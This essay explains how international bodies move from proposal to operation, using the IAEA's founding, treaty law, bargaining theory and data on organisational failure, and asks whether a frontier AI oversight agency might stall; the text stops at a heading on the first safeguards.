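# How new international bodies agree on mandate and membership, and whether a frontier AI body would stall

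## The steps from proposal to working body

An international body is an organisation that governments set up together to do work none of them can do well alone, such as inspecting nuclear plants, trying war criminals or commanding peacekeepers. A founding treaty, sometimes called a statute or charter, creates most of these bodies and fixes their powers, organs, members and voting rules. The mandate is the part of the treaty that sets out what the body may and must do.

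Governments often announce an international body long before it can act. Some bodies have started work within a few years of being proposed, while others still cannot do their job decades later. Researchers and campaigners are now proposing agencies to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Knowing where other bodies have stalled can help predict whether such an agency would stall too. Founding a body takes nine steps: proposal, negotiating group, adopted text, signature, ratification, entry into force, first board, first budget and first operation. Different people act at each step, and each step can fail for its own reasons.

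The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. It is a convenient example because it went from proposal to first board in under four years and the process is well documented.

### From proposal to adopted text

Anyone can propose an international body. President Eisenhower suggested an atomic agency to the United Nations General Assembly in December 1953, and in 1954 the Assembly unanimously called for its creation, according to the IAEA Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Preparatory Commission of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957). Campaigners and researchers can make proposals too, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several AI treaties they have outlined, some of which include agencies and numerical thresholds. But a proposal doesn't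 oblige anyone to act, and it fails if the governments that the body needs ignore it.

Next, a negotiating group of interested states writes a draft. For the atomic agency, twelve states met in Washington, and on 18 April 1956 all twelve approved the Working Level Meeting's *Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956). They sent it to every member of the United Nations and its specialised agencies, for a full conference in New York that autumn. Twelve states can trade concessions faster than eighty can, but the states outside the group never made those concessions and may reopen them. In this case they mostly left them alone. For example, the autumn conference kept the draft's rule on how many ratifications the Statute needed.

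Adoption is the formal act that fixes the wording. Negotiators may adopt a text by vote or by consensus, which means that no vote is held and no member formally objects. If they have not agreed on a voting rule, the default is two thirds of the states present and voting, according to the United Nations handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003). A threshold above one half, such as two thirds, is called a qualified majority. Eighty-one states approved the IAEA Statute unanimously; under the default rule, 54 of them could have adopted it even if the other 27 had voted against it.

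Consensus gives each participant something close to a veto, the power to block a decision alone. Voting removes that power only over the text. The 27 would still have been free not to join, and if they had included the states with the reactors and the uranium, winning the vote would have achieved very little.

### From signature to entry into force

The adopted treaty then opens for signature by ministers or ambassadors. A depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the original, records which states have signed and which have joined. Most modern multilateral treaties make signature subject to ratification, and according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, such a signature does not establish a state's consent to the treaty's obligations. In the meantime, the signatory's only duty is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty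 ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join, so a large number of signatures is weak evidence that the body will be established.

Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by the treaty, given after signature and usually after approval at home. The time between signature and ratification lets governments win over their legislatures and pass any laws the treaty requires. It is also the longest period in which the founding of the body is exposed to domestic politics. A parliament may vote the treaty down or never schedule the vote, and a new government may lose interest in what its predecessor signed. A state that missed the signing period can usually join later by accession, a single act with the same legal effect as ratification.

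Some states will ratify only with a reservation, a statement by which a state tries to exclude or change the effect of certain provisions for itself. Founders can forbid reservations, as those of the International Criminal Court did. Allowing them tends to bring in more members, but those members no longer all have the same obligations.

A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind the states that have ratified it. The founders set the required number of ratifications in the text, and the depositary counts them. The number has been as low as two, for a 1956 convention against slavery, and was sixty for the International Criminal Court. If the text contains no rule, the default is that every negotiating state must consent. This is so hard to achieve that, as of 2003, no treaty deposited with the Secretary-General had entered into force that way.

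Founders sometimes add a named-state condition, under which a treaty takes effect only once certain listed states have ratified it. The IAEA Statute contains a mild version. It required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so none of the five could delay the agency alone. Rules that require particular states or categories of states ensure that the countries with the most at stake are members from the start, but the United Nations observes that they normally delay entry into force. Treaties without such a rule can also take a long time. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the source of most of the rules above, opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

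While founders wait for a treaty to enter into force, they can agree to carry out all or part of it, which is called provisional application. They can also create a preparatory commission, a temporary body that sets up staff, rules and premises before the permanent one starts. The IAEA's commission began on 26 October 1956, the first day of signature, because the annex that created it took effect that day without any ratification. The April draft had listed its tasks as arranging the first conference and designating members of the first board. The final text added, among other things, studies of the first-year budget, the permanent staff and the site of the headquarters.

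### From a treaty in force to a first operation

A body whose treaty has just entered into force may exist only in law. It first needs a governing board, the smaller organ that takes most decisions between meetings of all members. The founding treaty normally specifies who chooses the board, but the usual procedure may not work for the first one. Under the IAEA's rules, the outgoing board designates part of the next board, and in 1957 there was no outgoing board. The founders had given that job to the preparatory commission and left the General Conference, the meeting of all members, to fill the remaining seats. If founders put off a dispute over seats during the negotiation, they must resolve it at this point before anyone can appoint a director or propose a budget.

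The first budget must be approved and then paid. At the IAEA, the board proposes the sum and the General Conference approves it or sends it back with recommendations. Both decide by two thirds of those present and voting, so a little over a third of the votes in either can block the money. The Statute requires administrative costs, including most inspection costs, to be met from assessed contributions, which members owe under an agreed scale, rather than from voluntary contributions, which they choose to make. A member whose arrears reach two years' dues loses its vote unless the Conference excuses it. That penalty may embarrass a small debtor, but it does not replace the missing money if the debtor is the largest contributor.

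A funding gap also arises earlier, because members owe nothing to an agency that does not yet exist. The IAEA's founders covered it by allowing the preparatory commission to borrow from the United Nations and take advances from governments. The 1983 statutes of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology could enter into force only after at least 24 states, including the host, had ratified them and satisfied themselves that the finances were secure. Such a condition guards against creating a body without money, but it also gives states that are reluctant to pay another way to delay the process.

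A body's first operation is when it starts the work its founders created it to do. Staff and premises are easier to plan. The IAEA's *List of Main Documents Prepared by the Preparatory Commission* (1957), dated 19 July, includes a first-year programme and budget, draft financial and staff regulations, and a draft agreement with the United Nations. The Statute entered into force ten days later, so the new board had these papers from its first meeting.

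The commission could not arrange the members' cooperation in advance. It expected the agency to depend on its more advanced members for trained people, nuclear material and the plants to process it, and it warned that research might have to go to outside contractors if the agency had no laboratory in its first year. A body whose job is verification depends on its members even more, because it can do nothing until states give it access. Verification means checking by inspection, measurement or records that parties do what they promised.

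### Founding a body without a new treaty

Governments can skip several of these steps, and they have three main ways of doing so.

An existing organisation can create a body by resolution. On 22 February 1993 the United Nations Security Council decided to create a tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia and asked the Secretary-General for proposals. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* supplied a draft statute, which the Council adopted that May. No state had to sign or ratify anything, and three months is very fast for an international court. Because the Council was using its enforcement powers, the result bound every member of the United Nations.

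But few organisations have powers of that kind. The General Assembly can set up committees and panels, but it generally cannot oblige a state to accept inspectors. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto the resolution. A resolution also does not provide people or equipment. The Council authorised an international force for Gaza in 2025, but the soldiers had to come from governments willing to send them.

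The second route is an executive agreement, which governments conclude on their own authority and without ratification. It may be a memorandum of understanding, or an exchange of notes in which one government signs a letter and the other signs a reply repeating its terms. Governments often choose an exchange of notes because it is fast, and sometimes to avoid the legislature, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. A document's label does not decide its legal force, and an executive agreement can bind a government internationally as firmly as a treaty. But it tends to lack parliamentary support, which soon becomes a problem if the new body needs domestic laws or large yearly payments. A later government may also find the arrangement easier to abandon.

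A political declaration is the quickest option, since leaders can agree on one at a single summit. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to show that they do not intend to create legal duties, though some declarations are treaties, such as the 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. A body that rests on a declaration alone can convene meetings, publish research and run voluntary tests. Its members have no legal duty to give it money or access, and they can leave simply by no longer attending.

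People who think about AI agreements disagree over how to trade speed against binding force. Scholefield and colleagues found that most who want binding limits on AI development propose treaties, while others judge that negotiating and ratifying one would take too long and prefer declarations, codes of conduct and standards. Some see a middle way in the framework convention, a broad treaty that sets general aims first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. This can bring a first text into force sooner, but the hard terms still have to be agreed in the protocols, and states can decline each protocol separately.

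### When a founding has stalled

A founding that takes several years may be normal if ratifications are arriving and a preparatory commission is hiring. A founding has stalled when it has missed its own deadline, or has no agreed text, seats or resources, so that the body cannot do its main task. Stalls come in four kinds, which differ in what is missing and who could supply it.

- There is no agreed text. Negotiators spent years on an inspection body for the Biological Weapons Convention and broke off in 2001 without one. Only the negotiating governments can repair this.
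- The text exists but has not entered into force, as with the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996, which needs 44 named states to ratify and has never had them all. The decision here lies with the governments and legislatures of the states still missing.
- The body is in force but lacks seats or resources. The UN Military Staff Committee has met since 1946, and members have never assigned it the standing forces that it was supposed to help direct.
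- The body is at work on less than its main task, like the International Seabed Authority, which in its first three decades licensed exploration of the deep seabed but no commercial mining. It may need a further set of rules, or members may have to give up something they would rather keep.

The last two are easy to overlook from outside. A body in that condition can have a headquarters, a director and an annual report, and counting its signatures and ratifications won't reveal the problem.

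## Why states that want a body still disagree on its terms

Two governments can both want an agency and still fail to create it for years because each prefers a different draft of its treaty. Each may want to host the headquarters, hold an extra board seat or pay a smaller share of the budget. A better offer can settle this kind of dispute, but no draft will satisfy a government that would rather have no agency. The two situations are hard to distinguish from outside because in both, the talks go on and nobody signs.

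### Telling a hard bargain from a refusal

In political science, "deadlock" means that no possible agreement would leave both sides better off than having none. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) argued that when talks fail, scholars should also consider whether a state is rejecting today's offer because it hopes for a better one later. Two signs suggest this: the state is worse off without an agreement, and its negotiators spend their effort on which side will give way.

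The American–Soviet arms talks of the 1950s show how hard it can be to tell whether a state is refusing any agreement or holding out for better terms. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. Fearon cites a memo of June 1955 in which John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that Washington should not give up that bargaining power without getting much in return. Dulles knew the race was expensive and expected the Soviets to tire of it first. Fearon accepts that "Deadlock" may be a fair description of the arms talks alone, but he argues that they were part of a larger bargain in which Washington was holding out. Private papers like this memo are the best evidence of motive, but they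 usually become public too late to help anyone judge a negotiation under way.

Behaviour near a deadline is an observable sign of whether a government wants a deal. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. A government that did not want a deal would have had no reason to hurry. A missed deadline is weaker evidence, because the parties may not have believed it was final. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies, but they eventually reached a deal.

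A state's response when its rivals grant its main demand can also show whether it wants the body. If it signs, it was bargaining, but if it raises a new and equally large objection, it probably doesn't want the body. This check can't show what Washington or Moscow wanted in the nuclear control talks of 1946, because neither granted the other's main demand.

A government may also want the body but doubt that the others would keep to its terms. If nobody can detect cheating, governments have little reason to fight over the terms. In that case, Fearon expects them to discuss how to make monitoring work, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. The Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory because it thought the inspectors would spy. After six years of argument over inspections for a complete nuclear test ban, the two sides settled in 1963 for a limited ban, which each could check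 without entering the other's territory. Better monitoring technology could have solved that problem, though a better split of the benefits would not have.

### Why it can pay to wait

Suppose a new body would be worth 10 a year to two states together. One draft of its treaty gives the first state 6 and the second state 4, and the other draft reverses the shares. Each state values next year at 0.9 of this year. If a state concedes now, it receives 4 a year permanently:

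4 + (4 × 0.9) + (4 × 0.81) + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40

If the state waits a year and its rival yields, it receives 6 a year starting next year, which is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 today. If the rival does not yield, the state can concede a year late and get 0.9 × 40 = 36. Conceding now is worth 40, so waiting risks 4 to gain 14. Waiting is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival yields is above 4 ÷ 18, or about 22%.

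The other state can make the same calculation, so both may wait. Together they lose 10 for each year they wait, even though both would have been better off with either draft than with neither.

Now suppose the terms lapse at the end of year two whatever happens. Conceding gives a state 4 + 3.6 = 7.6, while waiting gives it at most 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, even if its rival is certain to yield. Neither state therefore has a reason to hold out.

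This is the core of Fearon's argument: the longer the terms will last, the more it pays to hold out for better ones. His model is a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides pay to stay in and the first to quit loses the prize. If the total benefit is 1 a year, the average delay, when nobody yields at the start, is

(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are one state's shares under its better and worse drafts, r is the rate at which states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are any further yearly costs that the two states suffer without an agreement. In the example the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and there are no further costs, so the average delay is about 2.4 years. If the states valued next year at 0.99 of this year instead of 0.9, it would be about 25 years. High costs of going without an agreement shorten the wait. In one of Fearon's own calculations, where those costs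 are large compared with the prize, states settle within a year about 63% of the time even in the slowest case.

Earlier theorists had stressed that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats has more years of retaliation to fear. Fearon agrees that this makes an agreement easier to keep, but argues that it also makes the agreement harder to reach in the first place.

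In standard models where both sides know everything and can make any offer, they agree at once. The two states here could write a 5–5 draft, or the state that gets 6 could pay the other 1 a year. Real founders have fewer options, because a headquarters can be in only one city and a new offer may have to get past several ministries and lobbies at home. Neither side knows the other's true minimum, so holding out can also be a way for a state to show that it is able to wait. Theorists have not settled what happens when offers are flexible but the sides know little about each other. When delay does little harm, the sides agree immediately in some models and hold out for a very long time in others.

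Historical cases suggest, but don't establish, that states bargain longer over agreements that will last. States have argued for decades over borders and islands, such as the Kurils between Russia and Japan, where a settlement would be permanent. They agree quickly on short-lived joint action to steady a currency. But territory also stirs up voters more than exchange rates do, which could also explain the difference, and Fearon says he could measure states' patience only roughly.

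Most founding talks also involve more than two states, so a state that holds out risks the others going ahead without it. France and Germany threatened Britain with this during the talks on the Single European Act, the treaty that aimed to complete the European Community's internal market. The threat doesn't work against a state that the body cannot do without, and a treaty that cannot take effect until certain named states ratify it gives those states formal protection against being left out.

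### When nobody knows who will gain

Oran Young, a political scientist who studied how states reach environmental agreements, thought long-lasting rules could be easier to agree on. If rules will apply for decades to circumstances nobody can foresee, a government can't tell which version will favour it, so it has reason to accept one it could tolerate in any position. Writers often call this a veil of uncertainty.

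In the same example, if each state thinks either draft is equally likely to give it the 6, both drafts are worth 5 a year to it, or 50 in total. Waiting a year for the other draft gives 45, so neither state waits. Partial uncertainty also discourages waiting. If a state is 75% sure which draft favours it, the two drafts are worth 5.5 and 4.5 a year to it. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the rival's chance of yielding is above 50%, compared with 22% when the state is certain.

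Young and Fearon therefore expect opposite effects from long-lasting terms, and which effect is stronger depends on what states can predict. A state usually can't predict which findings a research body will publish in twenty years, but it knows at once whether it has a permanent seat or a veto, or must pay a quarter of the budget, and those terms last as long as the treaty. Young's mechanism should work best for broad rules and worst for seats and votes. It also weakens if long negotiations give governments time to study who would win and lose.

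Uncertainty about the future makes agreement easier, but uncertainty about a rival's limits can delay it. States that do not know how long a rival can hold out may refuse to concede in order to find out, which turns the negotiation into a war of attrition. Both kinds of uncertainty can easily be present in the same negotiation.

### Fitting the terms to the problem

Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal developed an account called rational design. They assume that states choose an institution's features to suit the problem they face, and they compare institutions by membership, scope, control, flexibility and how far members centralise the work. In their account, the choice depends on how much states disagree over who gains, how tempted they are to cheat, how many of them there are, and what they are uncertain about.

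- **Membership.** States keep it narrow when cheating is the main danger, since a club can shut out those who will not comply. When the main dispute is over who gains, they admit more members, which gives them more trades to make.
- **Scope.** A dispute over who gains also pushes states to cover more issues, so that a government that loses on votes can win on money. More members, or a stronger temptation to cheat, have the same effect.
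- **Control.** Each member has less say as numbers grow, and those that contribute most get more say than the rest. Uncertainty about future conditions makes members keep more control for themselves.
- **Flexibility.** States make terms easier to change when they are unsure about future conditions or are fighting over gains. They make them harder to change as numbers grow, because renegotiating among many is slow.

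Rational design partly fits Fearon's argument, because founders who expect states to fight harder over permanent terms have a reason to make the terms less permanent. The two accounts differ over how smoothly that happens. Founders may all see that the largest contributors need extra votes and still spend years arguing over which states qualify and how many votes each gets. Rational design is therefore better at explaining what sort of rule suits a body than at predicting when its founders will agree on one.

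The theory also assumes that founders have a good deal of foresight. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, objects that the theory predicts members will renegotiate an organisation that isn't working, whereas many leave it to drift. One of her cases is CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation. Its founders put the secretariat in Georgetown to acknowledge the role of Guyana's prime minister in creating the organisation. Guyana was fairly well off by regional standards at the time, but it later became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere. Violent crime in the capital rose, and by 2012 the secretariat was struggling to fill its senior posts. The founders had no reason to expect this when they chose Georgetown.

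### What expiry dates and review clauses buy

An expiry date ends the treaty unless members renew it, and a review clause schedules a discussion of its terms. Founders use both to make concessions feel less permanent, but the effect depends heavily on their details.

The two-year example above had a fixed calendar end date, so every year of delay used up part of the benefit. Most expiry clauses instead run from signature or entry into force, so a delay postpones the benefit without shortening it. If the body closes for good at the end of its term, waiting is still worthwhile when its chance of success is above 22%, the same threshold as for permanent terms.

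A term like this does help if states expect to renew the body on fairer conditions. The table assumes that they renew on time and that each then receives 5 a year permanently.

| First terms last | Concede now | Wait, rival yields | Wait, rival does not yield | Waiting pays if the rival's chance of yielding is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently | 40.0 | 54.0 | 36.0 | 22% |
| Ten years | 43.5 | 50.9 | 39.1 | 37% |
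| Five years | 45.9 | 48.7 | 41.3 | 62% |
| Two years | 48.1 | 46.7 | 43.3 | Never |

A short first term makes it matter less which state gets the worse terms in the first round, because that state can soon renegotiate and has a working body in the meantime. But this assumes prompt renewal on even terms, which is optimistic. The state that did better the first time may insist on keeping its share, and if renewal fails, the body closes. A body with a few years left may also struggle to recruit good staff or persuade members to pay for laboratories, and members have less to lose by cheating near the end.

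International organisations rarely seem to end because their treaties expire. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 had ceased to exist by 2015, only four of them because their treaty expired. One was the European Coal and Steel Community, which ended in 2002. But most founding treaties have no end date, and the risk for those that do can't be estimated without knowing how many there are.

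A review clause is safer for the body because the old terms continue if members cannot agree on new ones, but for the same reason it may offer the losing side very little. If the state that gets 6 can block any change, the loser should treat the terms as permanent, and the threshold goes back to 22%. The Charter of the United Nations put a proposal for a review conference on the agenda of the General Assembly's tenth annual session. Members have never held that conference, and all five permanent members of the Security Council must still ratify any amendment to the Charter. Before accepting poor terms in return for a review, a founder should find out who can block changes and what happens to the old terms if someone does.

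### How often international organisations fail

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Of these, 218 (39%) ended, at an average age of 23 years. Every organisation in the sample was founded at least ten years before 2015, and 47 of them, or about 8%, ended within ten years of being founded.

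The 39% overstates how often cooperation broke down, because successor organisations replaced 61 of the 218 and another 40 merged with or joined other bodies. Members formally dissolved 58, and 48 fell into disuse, which she usually identified by ten years without activity. Counting only dissolution, disuse and expiry gives 110 organisations, or about a fifth of the sample.

Of the organisations with worldwide membership, 28% ended, compared with 41% of regional ones. Technical and scientific bodies lasted longer than most. Security organisations were the most likely to end, but that result is statistically significant only if organisations with successors count as having survived. Organisations with more members also survived more often, but this may be because successful organisations attract members. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 major organisations that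 have ended since 1815, though major ones ended at a much lower rate than minor ones.

None of these figures directly measures bad founding terms, because even a well-designed body can lose its purpose when its members go to war. Bodies ended most often around the world wars and in the 1930s, and endings rose again after the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, likewise finds that outside shocks are a leading cause.

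An organisation can also survive without doing much. Gray studied seventy international economic organisations that aimed for free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She classed about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. A zombie still met or appeared in the standard yearbook of international organisations, but its members traded less with one another than their size, distance and other basic characteristics would predict. She coded organisations year by year, so the percentages seem to describe their condition over time, not how each one ended up. That helps explain why her share of dead organisations is much lower than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's.

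Trade is a strict test that can miss useful work. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade, its original purpose, but later built what many regard as Africa's most effective regional peacekeeping system. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) argues that stagnation need not mean failure, because regular meetings preserve an organisation's legal authority and its members' habit of working together until politics improves. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped convening in 1994 and did not meet in full again until 2012, but a body founded to inspect something urgent can't wait eighteen years.

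Neither data set can show how often a proposed body never opens. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni required a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and Gray left out agreements that existed only on paper. If governments never agreed on a text, or agreed on one that never entered into force, the body is usually in neither sample. The 8% is therefore a rate of early failure among bodies that had already been founded, and the failure rate from proposal onwards must be higher. Measuring that rate would require a list of serious proposals compiled before their outcomes were known.

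Famous deadlocks cannot fill that gap, because people remember them for lasting so long. If nine negotiations in ten took a year and the tenth took twenty, every ten would include nine years of quick talks and twenty years of slow ones. At any given moment, about 70% of the negotiations under way would be deadlocked, even though only 10% of those that began ever were.

Fearon describes another bias, which hides failures. States seldom negotiate seriously if they think nobody could enforce the result, so those cases leave few records. Well-documented talks may therefore make disputes over terms look like the main obstacle, even if doubts about enforcement prevented more agreements across all the problems states might have tackled. He suggests following one issue, such as arms control, over a long period, including years without negotiations.

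## Setting the mandate

Founders usually have to settle the mandate first, because a government can't judge what a board seat or a tenth of the budget is worth until it knows what the body may do. The mandate also sets what the body may do to its own members, which is normally harder to agree on. Far more governments object to an agency that can inspect their laboratories than to one that trains engineers.

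### Strong, narrow or unfinished

Founders can give the body, from the first day, every power the problem seems to need. They might do this because governments may never again focus on the subject as much as they do at the founding, and because a weak body can give false comfort or take the place of a better one. But every state the body needs must then accept the strictest terms before it has seen the body work. If those terms are permanent, Fearon's argument suggests that states will hold out a long time for better ones.

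Founders can also start with a narrow task that few states object to and add powers later. The body opens sooner, and members get used to it before being asked for more. But each new power needs fresh consent, and states that do well under the narrow mandate have little reason to give it. The body may also gain those powers years after the problem that prompted its creation.

A third method is a framework treaty, which leaves its hardest matter to a later annex or protocol. If the treaty can take effect without the missing part, the body starts work with a gap in its mandate. Otherwise, the founders still have no body after adopting the text, and a state that lost an argument over the main text can reopen it as a condition of agreeing to the annex.

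### The Baruch Plan and the UN Atomic Energy Commission

For nuclear energy, governments tried the strong mandate first. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of control. Its members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. At the time only the United States had atomic bombs.

The American plan came from a group under David Lilienthal, later the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist who took part in the talks, called the group's report almost as revolutionary in politics as nuclear energy was in technology. According to his *When the IAEA was born* (Goldschmidt, 2006), the group concluded that neither a weapons ban nor inspections would work while nations ran their own nuclear plants. It therefore proposed a single international authority that would own nuclear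 ores and fuels, operate the fuel plants and power reactors, and carry out research, even on explosives. Inspectors would still search for secret activity, but their job would be simpler, because any dangerous plant in national hands would be a violation whatever its purpose.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the plan on 14 June 1946, adding a provision that no government could veto the immediate punishment of a state that seriously violated the treaty. Control would pass from nations to the authority in stages that nobody had yet specified, and the United States would hand over its bombs only in the last one.

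Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. His draft convention banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required states to destroy their stocks within three months of the convention taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. The Soviet Union later accepted periodic international inspections, but it still rejected international ownership and management because they would limit its sovereignty.

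The two sides disagreed about sequence because each proposal would have left one of them exposed in the meantime. Baruch's would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and give up its nuclear plants while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have had the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building some. A detailed timetable in which both sides gave something up at each stage might have brought them closer to agreement, but according to Goldschmidt, the commission never studied the period when the United States would be handing over its weapons.

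Baruch forced a vote on the plan on 30 December 1946. Ten states voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Western experts spent 1947 refining the plan while the Soviet representative watched with amusement and occasionally pointed out its faults. The experts spent many meetings on whether the authority should own uranium still in the ground. Belgium and Brazil, which had deposits, won the right to keep theirs until it was mined. The experts also gave the authority power to set yearly mining quotas and the sole right to make nuclear explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise a secret programme.

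In 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the commission told the Security Council that it had reached an impasse, and it suspended its work. The Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution endorsing the majority's plan. That November, the General Assembly approved the plan by 40 votes to 6 and asked for another attempt, but the commission suspended its work again in July 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb a month later.

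#### Why it failed

Neither the veto clause nor international ownership is enough on its own to explain why Baruch's plan failed, though Moscow had real objections to both. The veto clause would have removed Moscow's main protection in an organisation where it was usually outvoted, and international ownership would have put foreign managers in charge of part of the Soviet economy. But in 1954 Moscow again demanded a ban on atomic weapons first, this time as a condition for discussing a new agency, even though that agency would own no national plants and could not override a veto.

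A third explanation is that Moscow would have refused any terms because it had already decided to build the bomb. Goldschmidt leans towards this view. He notes that the first Soviet reactor started up four days before the vote, and infers that the Soviet Union had chosen to rely on its technicians rather than negotiate from weakness. The reactor shows that the programme was well advanced, but a government that was unsure of a deal would have kept building too. The United States also continued its weapons programme while the commission was sitting, and tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946.

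Critics of Washington argue instead that it offered terms it expected Moscow to refuse. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders had agreed to keep nuclear knowledge secret and to buy up all available uranium, so they had little reason to hurry. But the plan would have put American plants under international control as well.

The documents best support the explanation that the plan failed because each government wanted the other to go first, and neither wanted an agreement badly enough to take that risk itself. The evidence is weaker on whether a better timetable would have saved the plan. Goldschmidt, who had been a Western delegate, wrote decades later, and Soviet notes record what Moscow demanded, which may differ from what it would have accepted.

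### From Eisenhower's bank to the IAEA's Statute

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain also had nuclear bombs, and stockpiles had grown so large that a government could have hidden a substantial part of its own from any inspector. Eisenhower's proposal that December was much more modest than Baruch's. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium and fissionable material (which can fuel a reactor or a bomb) to an international bank, and the new agency would distribute it for peaceful uses such as electricity. According to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), Eisenhower thought the plan could start without the suspicion that any worldwide inspection system would cause. But he also wanted the plan to begin shrinking the stocks available for weapons, and he said that the Soviet Union had to take part.

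The table compares the two proposals with the Statute that governments adopted in 1956.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946–47 | Eisenhower's proposal, 1953 | IAEA Statute, 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear material** | The authority owns it | Nuclear powers pay some into a bank | Members offer what they choose |
| **Existing bombs** | The authority takes them in the last stage | Stocks shrink as the bank grows | No effect without a separate agreement |
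| **Inspection** | Worldwide | Implied, for the bank's material | Only for states that receive agency help or request it |
| **Punishment** | Immediate, with no veto | Not specified | Loss of help, and a report to the UN, where the veto applies |

#### What the drafters dropped

American diplomats gave up the disarmament aim within five months. On 1 May 1954 Dulles told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in a memorandum that the proposal was not a measure to control atomic weapons. At the 1956 conference American officials still spoke of turning bomb material to peaceful uses, but the Statute obliged nobody to do it. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, expected the agency to play little if any part in reducing the three existing arsenals. Both men had worked on the American side of the negotiations, so they had no obvious reason to belittle the result.

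Negotiators next scaled back the plan for a bank of nuclear material. An American draft from the summer of 1954 emphasised an agency that would broker supplies between countries, and a British draft was similar. Later versions allowed for both a broker and a bank. But by April 1956 the bank depended on a further agreement among the nuclear powers, according to Wadsworth's *Report of the Chairman, United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting* (1956). The Indian delegate openly challenged the United States to say how much material it would contribute, but it declined to name a figure. The IAEA did not open its own fuel bank until 2019.

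The drafters also left out matters that might have caused delay. Morehead Patterson, who led the American side until late 1955, wanted a broad framework and thought the agency could choose its own headquarters and work out its detailed functions later. The 1956 conference likewise left the phrase "military purpose" undefined. France had proposed a definition that would have allowed agency help for nuclear-powered submarines, while India wanted to refuse help to any country with a weapons programme. Delegates expected the governing board to decide cases as they came up.

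#### Why Moscow refused, and why it came back

In January 1954 the Soviet Union agreed to talk on condition that every second meeting dealt with a ban on nuclear weapons. In April Molotov insisted on the ban before any negotiation over peaceful uses. He argued that the small amounts of nuclear material going into a bank would not reduce the weapons stocks, but might persuade the world that somebody was dealing with the problem. He also pointed out that power reactors produce bomb material as a by-product, so an agency that spread reactors would increase the supply. The Americans had made a similar argument in 1946.

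The second point was technically sound, and the United States answered that inspectors could stop the diversion of material from reactors. On the ban, it replied that a paper promise might encourage an aggressor who expected the promise to delay a nuclear response. It added that it would go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary, and Dulles said so publicly at the General Assembly on 23 September 1954.

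In a note of 29 November 1954, Moscow dropped its demand for a weapons agreement. Goldschmidt writes that the Soviet Union was still insisting on one at the end of that year, but the State Department's history is the better guide because it summarises the note and was written within two years. On 18 July 1955 Moscow said it would join the negotiations and offered to contribute 50 kilograms of fissionable material once the parties had agreed to create the agency.

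Nobody on the Western side knew exactly why Moscow had changed its mind. The threat to proceed without it fits the timing, since Moscow dropped its condition about two months after Dulles's speech. Eisenhower's plan was also popular around the world, which made a refusal embarrassing. Bechhoefer and Stein suggested that both powers might have an interest in keeping the number of nuclear-armed states small. The Soviet offer came in the July note, before a large scientific conference in Geneva in August 1955, so the conference can't have caused it, although Goldschmidt places the offer just afterward. Talks among experts at the conference may have influenced the Soviet note of 1 October, which accepted the American-led draft as a basis and supported inspectors for projects that the agency assisted.

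Wadsworth, who succeeded Patterson, gave a less flattering explanation for the Soviet delegation's friendliness in 1956. He said that joining required very little. A member did not have to supply material, take part in a bank, place its bilateral deals under the agency or admit an inspector. Its only specific commitment was a small payment towards administration. The Soviet Union had tried to make the agency weaker still by proposing token stocks, a ceiling on the budget and a clause on sovereign rights. It lost most of those arguments but still voted for the text.

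#### The first safeguards

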